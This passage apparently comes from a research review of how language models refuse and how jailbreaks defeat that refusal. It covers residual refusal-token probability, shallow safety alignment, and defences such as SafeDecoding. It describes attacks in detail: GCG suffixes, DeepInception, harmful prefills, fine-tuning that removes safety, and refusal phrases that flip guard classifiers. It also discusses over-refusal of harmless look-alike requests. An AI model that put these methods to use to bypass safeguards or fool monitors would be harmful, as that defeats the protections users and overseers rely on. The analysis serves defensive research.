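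The third comparison runs the same prompts through the base model, to estimate how much of the probability on refusal words predates refusal training. A match would not show that this probability is noise, since some base models also refuse. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, used the base model to choose their refusal words. They selected tokens that became more probable on harmful prompts after chat training, then dropped those that were also common in harmless replies. One of the resulting lists still contains the ordinary words "but" and "information".

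### Temporal Logit Observability

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, ran the wrapper comparison on 12 combinations of model and attack. Their method, Temporal Logit Observability, tracks the balance between complying and refusing words as a model writes. They applied it to the 2024 chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The attacks were a multi-turn conversation, an optimised suffix called GCG, and a storytelling template called DeepInception. They tested each combination with 60 harmful requests and 60 harmless ones in the same attack format, and a classifier judged which replies to the harmful requests were harmful.

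At each step they compute a margin,

S = (mean of the ten highest logits on a complying list) − (mean of the ten highest logits on a refusing list)

The complying list includes "Sure" and "Step 1", and the refusing list includes "I cannot", "Sorry" and "illegal". A positive margin favours compliance. The table gives the average margin just before the first word and the *attack success rate*, which is the share of harmful requests on which the attack obtained a harmful answer.

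| Model | Attack | Attack success rate | Margin, harmful | Margin, wrapped harmless | Gap in successful attacks | AUC for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Multi-turn | 5.0% | 1.45 | 6.38 | 1.0 | 0.924 |
| Llama | GCG | 8.3% | 0.62 | 4.29 | 0.0 | 0.935 |
| Llama | DeepInception | 55.0% | 4.43 | 6.50 | 1.3 | 0.699 |
| Mistral | Multi-turn | 5.0% | 4.51 | 5.25 | 0.4 | 0.737 |
| Mistral | GCG | 56.7% | 3.14 | 4.76 | 1.1 | 0.745 |
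| Mistral | DeepInception | 80.0% | 3.04 | 3.10 | 0.1 | 0.542 |
| Qwen | Multi-turn | 40.0% | 11.97 | 12.89 | 0.6 | 0.536 |
| Qwen | GCG | 76.7% | 7.13 | 12.80 | 5.6 | 0.511 |
| Qwen | DeepInception | 58.3% | 7.86 | 12.52 | 4.0 | 0.619 |
| Gemma | Multi-turn | 18.3% | 4.67 | 9.74 | 4.6 | 0.700 |
| Gemma | GCG | 33.3% | 4.46 | 8.63 | 3.0 | 0.723 |
| Gemma | DeepInception | 38.3% | 4.63 | 6.69 | 0.6 | 0.792 |

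In all 12 combinations, the margin is lower for harmful requests than for harmless ones in the same wrapper. If the remainder were pure noise, about half the differences should have gone the other way. But residual refusal probability concerns cases where the model is about to comply, and the harmful column averages over both successful and failed attacks. In the first row, 57 of the 60 attacks failed. Park and colleagues also report where the successful attacks lie between the harmful and harmless averages. The sixth column, calculated from those positions, shows how far the successful attacks alone lie below the harmless requests.

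The gap shrinks considerably in some rows. For Llama under GCG it disappears, though that row has only five successes. For Mistral under DeepInception there was hardly a gap before, and noise is enough to explain it. For Qwen under GCG the gap stays very large. A typical complying word was about 1,300 times as likely as a typical refusing word when the attack succeeded, and about 360,000 times as likely when the wrapped request was harmless. Refusing words were improbable in both cases, but their odds relative to complying words were about 270 times higher when the request was harmful.

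That improvement had no visible connection with whether attacks on Qwen succeeded. The last column gives the chance that the margin correctly tells a successful attack from a failed one, and for Qwen under GCG it is barely above 50%. The estimate is rough because only 14 attacks failed. Still, if the leftover probability came from a tendency to refuse that the attack only just overcame, attacks should have failed more often on the prompts where that tendency was strongest.

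Two things limit what the gaps show. The margin depends on both complying and refusing words, so it can fall because complying words have become less likely while refusing words have not changed. Over the whole reply, the refusing list alone predicted success with an AUC of 0.622, compared with 0.784 for a measure that uses both lists. The harmless and harmful requests also seem to differ in topic, not just intent, since the words typical of harmless replies and refusals include "sleep", "cooking" and "solar". The gaps are evidence against noise, but alarming vocabulary could produce them as easily as harm.

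General uncertainty also accounts for much of the margin's predictive power in at least one case. On 60 Llama prompts, Park and colleagues predicted success from the distribution's entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, regardless of which words are likely. Entropy had an AUC of 0.898, compared with 0.932 for the margin.

### After the first word

Park and colleagues found that the highest-ranked refusing token is usually near the top of the vocabulary when the margin favours refusal, but falls by orders of magnitude in rank when the margin favours compliance. Across the steps of Llama's replies, only 2.0% to 3.2% of the 51 tokens on the refusing list, or one or two tokens at a time, were among the 20 most probable. This is compatible with Xu and colleagues' observation that "Sorry" stays among the likelier words, because that observation concerned the start of the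 reply.

Park and colleagues also used the margin to decide when to stop a reply. If the refusing list has not outscored the complying list at any of the first five tokens, the software halts the reply and substitutes a standard refusal. This cut the overall attack success rate from 39.6% to 13.1%, but had no effect on the multi-turn attack in any of the four models.

The rule raised no false alarms on plain harmless requests, so the refusing list must have outscored the complying list somewhere in the first five tokens of each reply, even though the request was harmless. This is probably because words like "Sure" and "Certainly" become unlikely once a reply is under way. A negative margin a few words in evidently does not indicate that a refusal is coming.

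When harmless requests came in an attack wrapper, the rule wrongly halted 46.0% of the replies. The researchers then also required the margin before the first word to be below 6.3. False alarms fell to 12.6%, but the rule now lowered the attack success rate by only 17.1 percentage points, down from 26.5, and it still halted 44.4% of Mistral's replies to wrapped harmless requests. The original rule responds in large part to the format of the attack.

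### Thresholds from harmless prompts

Wang and colleagues measured how much probability refusal words get on harmless coding problems in two *diffusion language models*, LLaDA-8B-Instruct and Dream-v0-Instruct-7B. These models start from a fully masked reply and fill it in over many steps, in no fixed order. The 95th percentile of refusal-word probability was 0.00589 for LLaDA and 0.00221 for Dream, so values up to about 0.6% and 0.2% are ordinary for these models.

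The thresholds are a good idea, but the paper's formula defines them for a single candidate word, while the later test applies them to the total over the whole list, which would pass more often. Coding problems are also very different from jailbreak prompts, and the harmless prompts had no wrapper. The numbers don't apply to models that write from left to right, because a diffusion model assigns probabilities to a position before the words around it are fixed.

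In the same experiments, the presence of a refusal word said little about whether an answer was safe. At some point during generation, a refusal word was the top candidate for one of the first 16 positions in 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers and 100% of its safe ones. For Dream, the figures were 96% and 100%. The length of time that the refusal probability stayed high separated safe answers from unsafe ones much better. In LLaDA, it stayed above the threshold for an average of 7.4 consecutive steps in unsafe answers and 21.3 in safe ones.

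Wang and colleagues also tried a version of the unrelated-word control. They changed LLaDA's decoding so that it locks in a refusal word that stays probable for three steps, which lowered the attack success rate on one set of attacks from 8% to 6%. The rate was 9% when they used random words instead. This supports the idea that the refusal words matter, but the differences are two or three prompts in a hundred.

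### What one reading is worth

Suppose a model like LLaDA puts 3% on refusal words during a successful jailbreak, and someone began with a 50% credence in the noise reading and 25% in each of the other two. How far they should update depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the observation if noise is not the explanation, divided by its probability if noise is. Multiplying the prior odds against noise by this ratio gives the new odds.

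A value of 3% is above the 0.6% threshold, which harmless coding prompts exceed 5% of the time. If a link to the request always pushed the value over the threshold, the ratio would be 1/0.05, or 20. That is the most a single reading above a 95th-percentile threshold can be worth. More realistically, suppose such a link does so 60% of the time. Suppose also that harmless requests inside the wrapper exceed the threshold 40% of the time. (Both figures are invented.)

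| Baseline for noise | Chance of exceeding the threshold under noise | Likelihood ratio | Credence in noise afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmless prompts | 5% | 12 | 8% |
| Wrapped harmless prompts | 40% | 1.5 | 40% |

A reader who uses the wrong baseline, plain harmless prompts, will almost abandon the view that the remainder is noise, whereas the right baseline, wrapped harmless prompts, should hardly change their mind. The weaker figure is plausible, since Park and colleagues' stopping rule halted about two-thirds of the successful attacks and 46% of the wrapped harmless prompts, a ratio of about 1.5. The same rule raised no false alarms on plain harmless prompts, so it looks almost infallible when compared against them.

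The 95th percentile doesn't show how often harmless prompts reach 3%, so 3% shouldn't count for more just because it is five times the threshold. Finding that frequency requires the rest of the distribution, and the upper tail is the hardest part to measure.

Seeing a residual on many prompts is better evidence against noise than seeing a large one. If 60 of 100 wrapped harmful prompts exceed the threshold, when about 40 would from noise alone, the combined likelihood ratio is 1.5^60 × (0.4/0.6)^40, or about 3,300. This assumes that the prompts are independent, but a hundred requests in one template are less independent than they look, and a hundred steps of a single reply are even less so.

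None of this changes how likely the lexical-habit reading is relative to the latent-disposition reading. Both predict a higher value for a request full of alarming words, so in the example they end up equally likely, at 46% each with the first baseline and 30% each with the second.

### Which remainders noise explains

Smoothing alone explains a probability of a few millionths per word. The ordinary plausibility of an apology can explain much more, perhaps several percent inside a strange prompt, as long as apologies are about as probable when the same wrapper contains a harmless request. Of the 12 combinations of model and attack that Park and colleagues tested, Mistral under DeepInception fits this explanation best. The token "I" needs the most caution, because its probability rises with uncertainty and it also begins compliant replies.

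If the probability of refusal words differs between harmful and harmless requests in the same wrapper, and the difference persists over many prompts and when measured against unrelated words, noise cannot explain it. The results for Qwen under GCG come closest to meeting that standard, but they lack the comparison with unrelated words. Refusal words were over a thousand times less likely than complying ones in those results, so anyone judging by size alone would have dismissed the remainder. Size is a poor test for noise, since a remainder of 0.01% may depend on what the user asked for while one of 3% may be noise.

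## The case for a shallow habit of wording

If a harmful request leaves more probability on "Sorry" than a harmless request in the same wrapper, noise can't explain the difference, but a habit of wording can. On the lexical-habit reading, refusal training taught the model to open with certain words after alarming requests, and a jailbreak overcomes most of that tendency but not all of it. The argument has four premises:

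1. Refusals nearly always open with one of a few stock phrases.
2. After such a phrase, a model will finish the refusal even if it has had no safety training.
3. Safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply.
4. The request's wording triggers the phrase, rather than the harm that an answer would do.

Most of the published evidence concerns the phrases used in refusals and the first few tokens. The claim about what triggers a refusal matters more, since a model that refused because of the harm could also open its reply with a stock phrase.

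### Stock phrases and what follows them

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) make the best-known version of the case in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, using models that are now old. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". A chat version of Gemma-7B began 96.7% of its replies with "I am unable". This regularity alone proves little, because call-centre staff who have good reasons for declining a refund also follow a script.

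The researchers then put refusing phrases at the start of replies by base models. With no such phrase, the Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. With one of five refusing openings, the figure fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%. Fuller phrases worked better, with the figure at 14.4% after "I apologize" and 2.1% after "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma-7B base model, the figure fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. The base models gave fewer harmful answers because they followed an ordinary pattern in written text, where people who begin by declining usually go on declining.

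Refusal training can therefore take the shortcut of making "I cannot" likely after harmful requests, and the rest of the refusal will follow. But the phrase doesn't determine when the model should use it. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) reports a test in which Llama-3.1-8B's replies began with a fixed refusing phrase. A judge rated 99.0% of its replies to one set of harmful requests as safe, but the refusal rate on a set of harmless requests rose from 10% to 29%. A chat model that refuses harmful requests and answers most others must have some way of telling them apart, and proponents of the lexical-habit reading have to show that it is superficial.

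### Why training changes the opening most

To find where in a reply a chat model differs from its base model, Qi and colleagues used the *KL divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_v p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

Here p is the chat model's distribution over the next token and q is the base model's. The divergence is zero when the two are identical. The researchers fed the chat and base models the same harmful answers and computed the divergence at each position. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have.

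Part of the reason is that people who write example refusals for training don't write ones that start by giving harmful instructions and then stop. In reinforcement learning, a model that consistently opens with a refusal almost never starts a harmful answer, so there is little to penalise later in the response.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same penalty as training on ordinary text, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the next token in the example refusal. The derivative of this penalty with respect to that token's logit is −(1 − p), so training pushes hard on tokens with a low probability and barely at all on those whose probability is already high. Suppose a base model gives "Sorry" a probability of 2% at the start of a reply, and gives "can't" 95%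 after "Sorry, I". The push is then 0.98 on "Sorry" and 0.05 on "can't".

Lyu and colleagues prove a more general result. If the base model gives every token after some position a probability above 1 − ε, then the gradient of its next-token distribution at those positions stays below C√(2ε), where C limits how strongly the model's parameters affect its logits. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the measured probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens, but only to around 0.5. At ε = 0.5 the bound is C, which does not guarantee any reduction, so the theorem describes a more extreme version of the tendency seen in these models.

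The early peak is also not specific to safety. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, compared a Llama base model with a Llama chat model on both harmful and harmless prompts. They counted the tokens to which the base model gave more probability than the chat model did. The count fell from about 45 at the start of the reply to 35 after the fifteenth token on harmful prompts, and from 30 to 25 on harmless ones. The most frequent of these tokens on harmful prompts were mostly line breaks, punctuation and other formatting. Chat training evidently changes how all replies begin, and some of the peak is probably a matter of style. (The comparison pairs a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 chat model, so the change of version may account for some of the difference.)

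Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, measured the change at the first token directly for 520 harmful prompts. Their version of the logit gap compares only the top refusing word with the top complying word. The table gives the median gaps and the odds they imply.

| Model | Gap, base | Gap, chat | Refusing to complying, base | Refusing to complying, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −3.8 | +1.5 | 1 to 45 | 4.5 to 1 |
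| Llama-3.2-1B | +0.8 | +12.7 | 2.2 to 1 | 330,000 to 1 |
| gemma-2-2b | +2.4 | +14.8 | 11 to 1 | 2.7 million to 1 |

The gap was wider in the chat model on at least 97.5% of the prompts in every family. In two of the three families, a refusing word already led in the base model on a typical harmful prompt. Li and Liu gave the base models the same chat format as the chat models, which may have contributed to this lead, since the format suggests that an assistant is about to reply.

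A push of this size can leave a sizeable probability on refusal under attack. Suppose a jailbreak lowers the gap by 16.2 in both versions of the Llama model. The chat model's gap falls to −3.5, which leaves about 3% on the refusing word if only the two leading words matter. The base model's gap falls to −15.4, which leaves about one in five million. Hard training on the opening could therefore account for the whole 3%, regardless of what in the request triggers that opening.

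### How easily the opening moves

If a model's safety depends on the opening of its response, changing that opening should undo it. When Qi and colleagues started Llama-2-7B-Chat's response with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, it did so 57.0% of the time.

Fine-tuning the same model on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers worked even better. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The model's distribution changed most at the first few tokens. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports a similar effect in five models, where harmful fine-tuning cut the probability of a refusing opening from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07.

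Qi and colleagues also repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty for moving away from the original distribution that was strong over the first five tokens and weak after them. The final attack success rate was 4.6% with the penalty and 88.9% without it. This is better evidence than the speed of the collapse, because it shows that keeping the opening fixed is nearly enough to keep the model safe on plain requests.

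These experiments establish that safety in Llama-2 depends on the first few tokens of the response, but not what leads the model to refuse. A model that recognised the harm and refused because of it would fail in the same way if that recognition could affect only those tokens.

### Alarming words or actual harm

Kim and Kim (2026) tested the trigger most directly in *Refuse without Refusal*. They split each refusal in a safety dataset into a stock statement ("I'm sorry, but I cannot…") and the reasons that follow it. They then trained base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, pairing the harmful requests with the statement alone, the reasons alone, or both. They tested the models on harmful requests and on harmless look-alikes such as "How do I blow up a balloon?"

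| Llama-3.1-8B trained on | Complied, harmful (two sets) | Complied, look-alikes (two sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Statement and reasons | 2%, 2% | 39%, 41% |
| Statement only | 3%, 2% | 48%, 44% |
| Reasons only | 2%, 6% | 71%, 60% |

The stock statement added little safety and made the model refuse far more harmless questions. On four benchmarks with jailbreak-style prompts, the model trained on reasons alone complied with 20% of harmful requests on average, and the model trained on both reasons and the stock statement complied with 21%.

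Kim and Kim also removed words from the look-alike questions to see which ones most affected the uncertainty of the first token. For the model trained on both parts, the most influential words were risky-sounding in 61% of the questions on one test set and meaningless in another 30%. For the model trained on reasons alone, they carried the meaning of the question in 99% of cases. The fixed formula seems to cause much of the drop in compliance with look-alikes, even when it has nothing to do with refusing. When every reason began with "Thank you for asking!", compliance fell from 71% to 44% on the first set.

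In another experiment, they attached the refusal statement only to training requests that contained a chosen word. With "shoot" as that word, compliance with harmless questions about shooting fell from 88% to 72%. With "money", compliance with harmless questions about money fell from 60% to 36%. But it also fell to 42% in each of the four versions that used a different word, so only part of the drop shows a link to the word "money". Each word had 50 questions, so some of the smaller drops amount to three or five questions.

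This is good evidence that training on stock refusals can produce a lexical habit, but weaker evidence that it produces nothing else. Even the model trained on both parts refused 98% of the harmful requests and only about 60% of the look-alikes, so it was responding to something besides alarming words, unless the look-alikes contain fewer of them. The training runs were also small and did not include the preference training that commercial chat models get.

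The experiment also implies that residual refusal probability can miss refusals. In Kim and Kim's example, the model trained on reasons alone declines to help blow up a house with a reply that begins "It is highly illegal and dangerous". The probability measured on refusal tokens like "Sorry" and "cannot" would be almost zero there, although the model is about as safe as the other models in the experiment.

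### Classifiers that trust an apology

Language models that judge replies can learn the same shortcut. Developers use *guard models*, classifiers that label a reply as harmful or harmless, to filter what chat models write. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) put a refusal phrase in front of harmful replies and left the rest unchanged. For 37.72% of the harmful replies, at least one of three such phrases changed the verdict of the guard WildGuard-7B from harmful to harmless. Three control phrases, including "The capital of France is Paris", did so for 0.71%.

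The effect grew as the phrase became a more complete refusal. "I cannot" alone flipped 4.63% of the verdicts, and "I cannot fulfill your request" flipped 21.35%. Phrases flipped verdicts in the middle or at the end of a reply as well as at the start.

Feng and colleagues call this the *refusal-cue shortcut* and trace it to the training data. WildGuard's training set contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labeled "unharmful", so a classifier trained on it can learn to label them correctly from the apology alone. Refusal phrases barely affected two guards trained on data derived from Aegis2, a dataset with more varied safe replies. They flipped 5.57% and 4.93% of the guards' verdicts, while control phrases flipped 5.28% and 3.55%.

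A guard classifies text rather than writing it, so the result applies to chat models only by analogy. It does show that a language model trained on uniform refusals can learn to rely on their wording, and that more varied data can largely prevent this. A judge with the same weakness would count an apology followed by harmful instructions as safe, and would exaggerate how much a refusing opening protects a base model. Feng and colleagues did not test GPT-4, the judge that Qi and colleagues used.

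### Refusals before refusal training

Base models refuse some harmful requests, which they shouldn't do if refusal training simply added a habit. In tests from 2024, three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) refused 48% of harmful requests on average and 3% of harmless ones, while their chat versions refused 90% and 3%. The scoring looked only for stock openings, so it may have missed refusals worded differently.

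*SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports refusal rates of 48% for Llama-3-8B, 35% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 16% for Mistral-7B, also base models from before 2025. In each model, removing a small set of MLP units, less than 1% of the total, ended the refusals. Removing the same number of units at random affected harmful compliance much less. The search selected units for their ability to produce refusals, so the set may include some that only help to write the words of a refusal.

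One explanation is that these models' training data already contained chatbot refusals. The data for Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 is more recent than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Critics of the 2024 result pointed out that Qwen2's developers included instruction data and text generated by earlier Qwen models in its pretraining data, and that they may have done something similar for Qwen 1.5. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's data, which could also make harmful continuations rarer.

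This explanation is incomplete because LLaMA 1 still refused about half of the harmful requests, even though its web data predates ChatGPT. Its refusals were short and blunt, while those of its chat version, Vicuna, included long moral explanations. When the experimenters pushed LLaMA 1 to refuse more, its output was often a claim not to understand the request or not to know how to do it. The base versions of Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 refused much as their chat versions did, and the internal direction that controls refusal in the chat versions also controlled it in the base models. Chatbot text may therefore explain the style of the newer models' refusals better than it explains why base models refuse at all.

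The comparison is becoming harder to make because some developers now teach refusal during pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes turning harmful web pages into dialogues in which one speaker declines a request and explains why. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), a similar approach cut the success rate of attacks on a base model from 9.89% to as little as 1.01% before any fine-tuning.

These results are evidence both for and against the lexical-habit reading. They confirm that some of the probability on words like "Sorry" comes from ordinary text, and that chat training strengthens a tendency the model already has. But a base model that refuses 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones is distinguishing between them before anyone has trained it to use a stock phrase.

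### Forecasting a refusal

That distinction need not involve any wish to refuse, since a base model may only be forecasting what a careful assistant would say. If c stands for the kind of speaker who seems to be replying,

p(refusal | text) = Σ_c p(c | text) × p(refusal | text, c)

Suppose there are only two kinds of speaker, a careful assistant who refuses harmful requests 95% of the time and an indifferent one who refuses 2% of the time. A model that gives the two equal probability will predict a refusal with a probability of about 48%, like the average base model. If chat training raises the probability of the careful assistant to 95%, the figure becomes 90%, like the average chat model. If a jailbreak then lowers that probability to 1%, the figure falls to 3%, about two-thirds of which comes from the indifferent speaker. Nothing in this calculation represents a preference about harm,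 yet it reproduces a model that refuses, a jailbroken model that mostly doesn't, and the small probability of refusal that remains after the jailbreak.

The way a prompt describes the speaker can strongly affect whether a model refuses. Pythia 12B, an older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt labelled the speakers only as a user and an assistant. It refused all of them when the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite artificial intelligence assistant, although many of these refusals were claims of incompetence. Someone who wanted to avoid the harm would have had the same reason to refuse under either prompt.

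However, forecasting only partly fits the view that refusals are a habit of wording. To predict what a careful assistant would do, a model has to recognise the requests such an assistant would turn down, which may take a good understanding of harm. But making that prediction doesn't involve a commitment to being that assistant.

### Where a choice appears and how the model makes it

The main reply to the argument from shallowness is that where a model's behaviour changes doesn't show how the model computed that behaviour. A jury may deliberate for a week and then deliver its verdict in one word. In transcripts of only what the foreman said, convictions and acquittals would differ only in that word.

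A language model's first token can depend on the whole request in the same way, because attention carries information forward from every earlier position. The KL divergence compares the resulting distributions and doesn't measure what produced them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that the evidence for shallow alignment doesn't show that later training affects only style, or that safety is "merely an appended filter".

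*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens of a harmful answer. When the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, the model refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens. The marker contains no information about the request, so the refusal had to depend on the text before it. In this model, a token at the start of a turn does seem to reflect an assessment of all the preceding text.

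Supporters of the lexical-habit reading can still reply that the harmful text is full of alarming words, and that the marker is simply where the habit takes effect. The experiment distinguishes the model's computation from the place where it takes effect, but doesn't settle whether that computation tracks harm or vocabulary. It also shows a real weakness in the model, which largely fails to act on its initial assessment once it has started answering.

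### Training refusal deeper into the answer

Shallowness may also come from current training data rather than from a limit on what models can learn. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. After this training, a 40-token harmful opening succeeded 4.5% of the time, down from 57.0%. An optimised suffix succeeded on 19.0% of one set of requests, down from 65.6%.

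This approach showed limits in later tests. Zhang and colleagues report that after 500 harmful tokens, a version of Gemma-2-9B with similar training refused 47% to 61% of the time, far more often than the original model, which almost never did. But the training had mostly made the failure happen later in the reply. Lyu and colleagues found that training a model to recover from harmful openings protected it less well when harmful text appeared after a refusal had begun. They had more success with examples that placed the harmful text at many points in the reply.

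Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, got deeper effects from ordinary preference data by presenting the easier comparisons first. They started from three chat models without their original refusal training and measured how far the new training suppressed each token of an unsafe answer:

δ(t) = log p_before(y_t | context) − log p_after(y_t | context)

Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average suppression was 3.3 with standard preference training and 9.0 with theirs. The average attack success rate over five jailbreaks fell from 37.4% to 20.9%. A suppression of 3.3 makes a typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely than before, so the effect of standard training also reached well past the first few words.

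Other work changes what the model learns to do before it refuses. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the user's intent in writing and then commit to a decision. The trained model differs from the original throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision, and the difference fades afterward. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) trains a model to adopt a safe role instead of learning refusal wording, which reduced the success rate of forced affirmative openings on Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 6.74% to 1.86%.

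None of this shows that a deeper refusal is closer to a value, because a model can learn to write "I cannot fulfill your request" in the middle of an answer by the same kind of imitation that taught it to write that at the start. Bach and colleagues cut the success rate of harmful prefills on the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B from 47.5% to 0.2% by penalising, at every step, the tokens that the base model favoured more than the chat model did. This kept the two models' token distributions far apart throughout the reply. But in their related Llama comparison, the tokens that most often qualified for the penalty were formatting and punctuation, which have no obvious connection with harm.

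## The case for a suppressed safety disposition

The latent-disposition reading goes back to *SafeDecoding*, by Xu and colleagues. Its main example is Vicuna-7B, an open chat model from 2023, under the GCG suffix attack. "Sure" is by far the most probable first word of the reply, but "I", "Sorry" and "As" remain lower in the ranking. If the software samples one of those words instead, the model refuses. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign of "inherent awareness", and they built a defence that makes the refusing words more probable.

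The defence worked well, and later experiments restored refusals in other ways, for instance by restarting the model's turn in the middle of a harmful answer. These results all show that a jailbroken model can still refuse, but the latent-disposition reading also requires evidence that a disposition to avoid harm was active while the model complied.

### From a ranking to awareness

The ranking alone shows only that an apology is one of the more plausible ways to start the reply. "Sorry" counts as awareness only if it appears in the ranking because of what the user asked for. Xu and colleagues didn't compare harmful and harmless requests under the same attack. Park and colleagues later did, and their results make the premise plausible, though not for every attack.

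A suppressed safety disposition also requires that the model be responding to the harm, since a reaction to alarming words could give "Sorry" the same rank. *SafeDecoding* does not distinguish between the two. The model's assessment of the harm must also still be raising the probability of refusal, even though the attack lowers it by more. If the attack has prevented the model from forming that assessment at all, the probability on "Sorry" must have another source.

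It is also unclear what the model is supposed to be aware of. Xu and colleagues write of awareness of jailbreak attacks, but a model that had detected only the attack would treat harmful and harmless requests in the same jailbreak template alike. They tried to use this awareness by having a copy of Vicuna, fine-tuned for safety, classify prompts as attacks, but 98% of attacks with the DeepInception storytelling template still succeeded, compared with 100% when there was no defence. A small model from 2023 may simply be bad at classifying prompts, but it evidently couldn't report whatever awareness it had.

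Vicuna's refusals after "Sorry" add little evidence of a suppressed safety disposition, since Qi and colleagues found that base models also tend to finish a refusal that someone has started for them.

### What SafeDecoding amplifies

The defence starts with a second copy of the model, called the expert, that refuses more readily. To make it, Xu and colleagues gave the original model 36 harmful requests, collected two replies to each and kept the ones that GPT-4 judged to be refusals. They then fine-tuned the copy on these replies (72 at most) in less than a minute.

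At each of the first two steps of a reply, the software goes down both models' rankings until the two lists have at least five tokens in common. It gives each shared token a score,

score(v) = p_original(v) + α [p_expert(v) − p_original(v)]

with α set to 3, and rescales the scores to sum to 1. From the third token on, the original model writes alone.

When α is 3, the score equals 3 p_expert − 2 p_original, so a higher probability for a refusal token in the original model lowers that token's score. The table applies the formula to the five-token distribution from the earlier example, with invented probabilities for the expert.

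| Token | Original | Expert | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 84.7% | 70% | 0.41 |
| Here | 11.5% | 5% | −0.08 |
| I | 2.6% | 20% | 0.55 |
| Sorry | 0.9% | 4% | 0.10 |
| As | 0.3% | 1% | 0.02 |

"I" scores highest, even though the expert still gives "Sure" a higher probability, because the formula amplifies whatever the fine-tuning changed. If the original model had given "I" no probability, the score for "I" would have been slightly higher, at 0.60. Residual refusal probability in the original model helps only by keeping a refusal token ranked high enough to reach the shared list.

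On Vicuna, the defence cut GCG's attack success rate from 100% to 4%. Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of a list of refusal phrases, which favours a method that boosts those phrases. But the improvement was real, because GPT-4's ratings of harmfulness also fell, from 4.7 to 1.12 on a scale of 1 to 5.

The expert alone had already cut the rate to 8%. Adding the original model mainly made the combination helpful on ordinary questions. On MT-Bench, a ten-point test of general chat ability, the original scored 6.70 and the combination 6.63, while the expert, which tended to refuse even harmless prompts, scored 3.46.

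The expert doesn't have to come from the model it protects. Xu and colleagues trained one expert from Vicuna, using data from several models, and paired it with other models. On Guanaco, another chat model from 2023, the GCG attack succeeded 20% of the time with the Vicuna expert and 18% with Guanaco's own. If another model can supply the refusals, their return is weak evidence of what Guanaco itself retained under attack.

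A defender of the latent-disposition reading can point out that the expert needed little training. Fine-tuning on a few dozen of Vicuna's own refusals of plain requests, none of which contained an attack, was enough to make it resist attacks it had never seen. This suggests that the fine-tuning strengthened something already there, but that could have been a habit of apologising, which fine-tuning would strengthen just as quickly.

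### Forcing one word in the same model

A cleaner experiment would leave out the second copy. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, recorded the first token of each of a model's refusals, then made every reply begin with one of those tokens. The model wrote the rest as usual. Across four chat models and eight jailbreaks, they report that the models produced much less harmful output and that ordinary answers were still usable.

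For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the forced token was "I", which can begin a refusal or an answer. If "I" leads to "cannot" after a jailbreak and to an ordinary answer after a harmless question, the original model must be distinguishing the two prompts itself, at the second token. This supports the latent-disposition reading better than SafeDecoding does, because no expert model influences the reply.

But "I" isn't a neutral cue for this model. All its refusals of 50 plain harmful requests began with "I", and 96% began with "I cannot fulfill". When Gu and colleagues ran SafeDecoding on Llama-2 under GCG attack, 72% of the replies began with "I cannot fulfill" and 24% with "I apologize". A model that has learned to continue "I" with "cannot fulfill" whenever the prompt contains alarming words would produce the same kind of openings. Gu and colleagues describe the opening tokens as a learned shortcut.

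The diffusion language models that Wang and colleagues studied give a more literal example of suppression. In nearly all of LLaDA's unsafe answers, a refusal word was the top candidate at some point, but the model made such a word permanent in only 4.1% of them, compared with 98% of the safe answers.

Wang and colleagues also tried locking in "sorry" or "can't" at a chosen step if it was the top candidate at that step. Doing this in the first few steps made answers safer, but the benefit faded at later steps. Base models benefited too, which can't be a result of safety training. Starting the reply with a full refusal sentence cut the attack success rate on LLaDA's base model from 86.3% to 7.7%. Early refusal words affect how the answer turns out, but we would expect that under the lexical-habit reading too.

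### A new turn in the middle of an answer

The largest recoveries come from Zhang and colleagues, who raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate from less than 25% to more than 95% by inserting the *assistant header*, the marker that opens the assistant's turn, into a harmful answer. A deliberately misaligned GPT model wrote the harmful text in these prefills, and the tested model wrote up to 20 more tokens after each new header.

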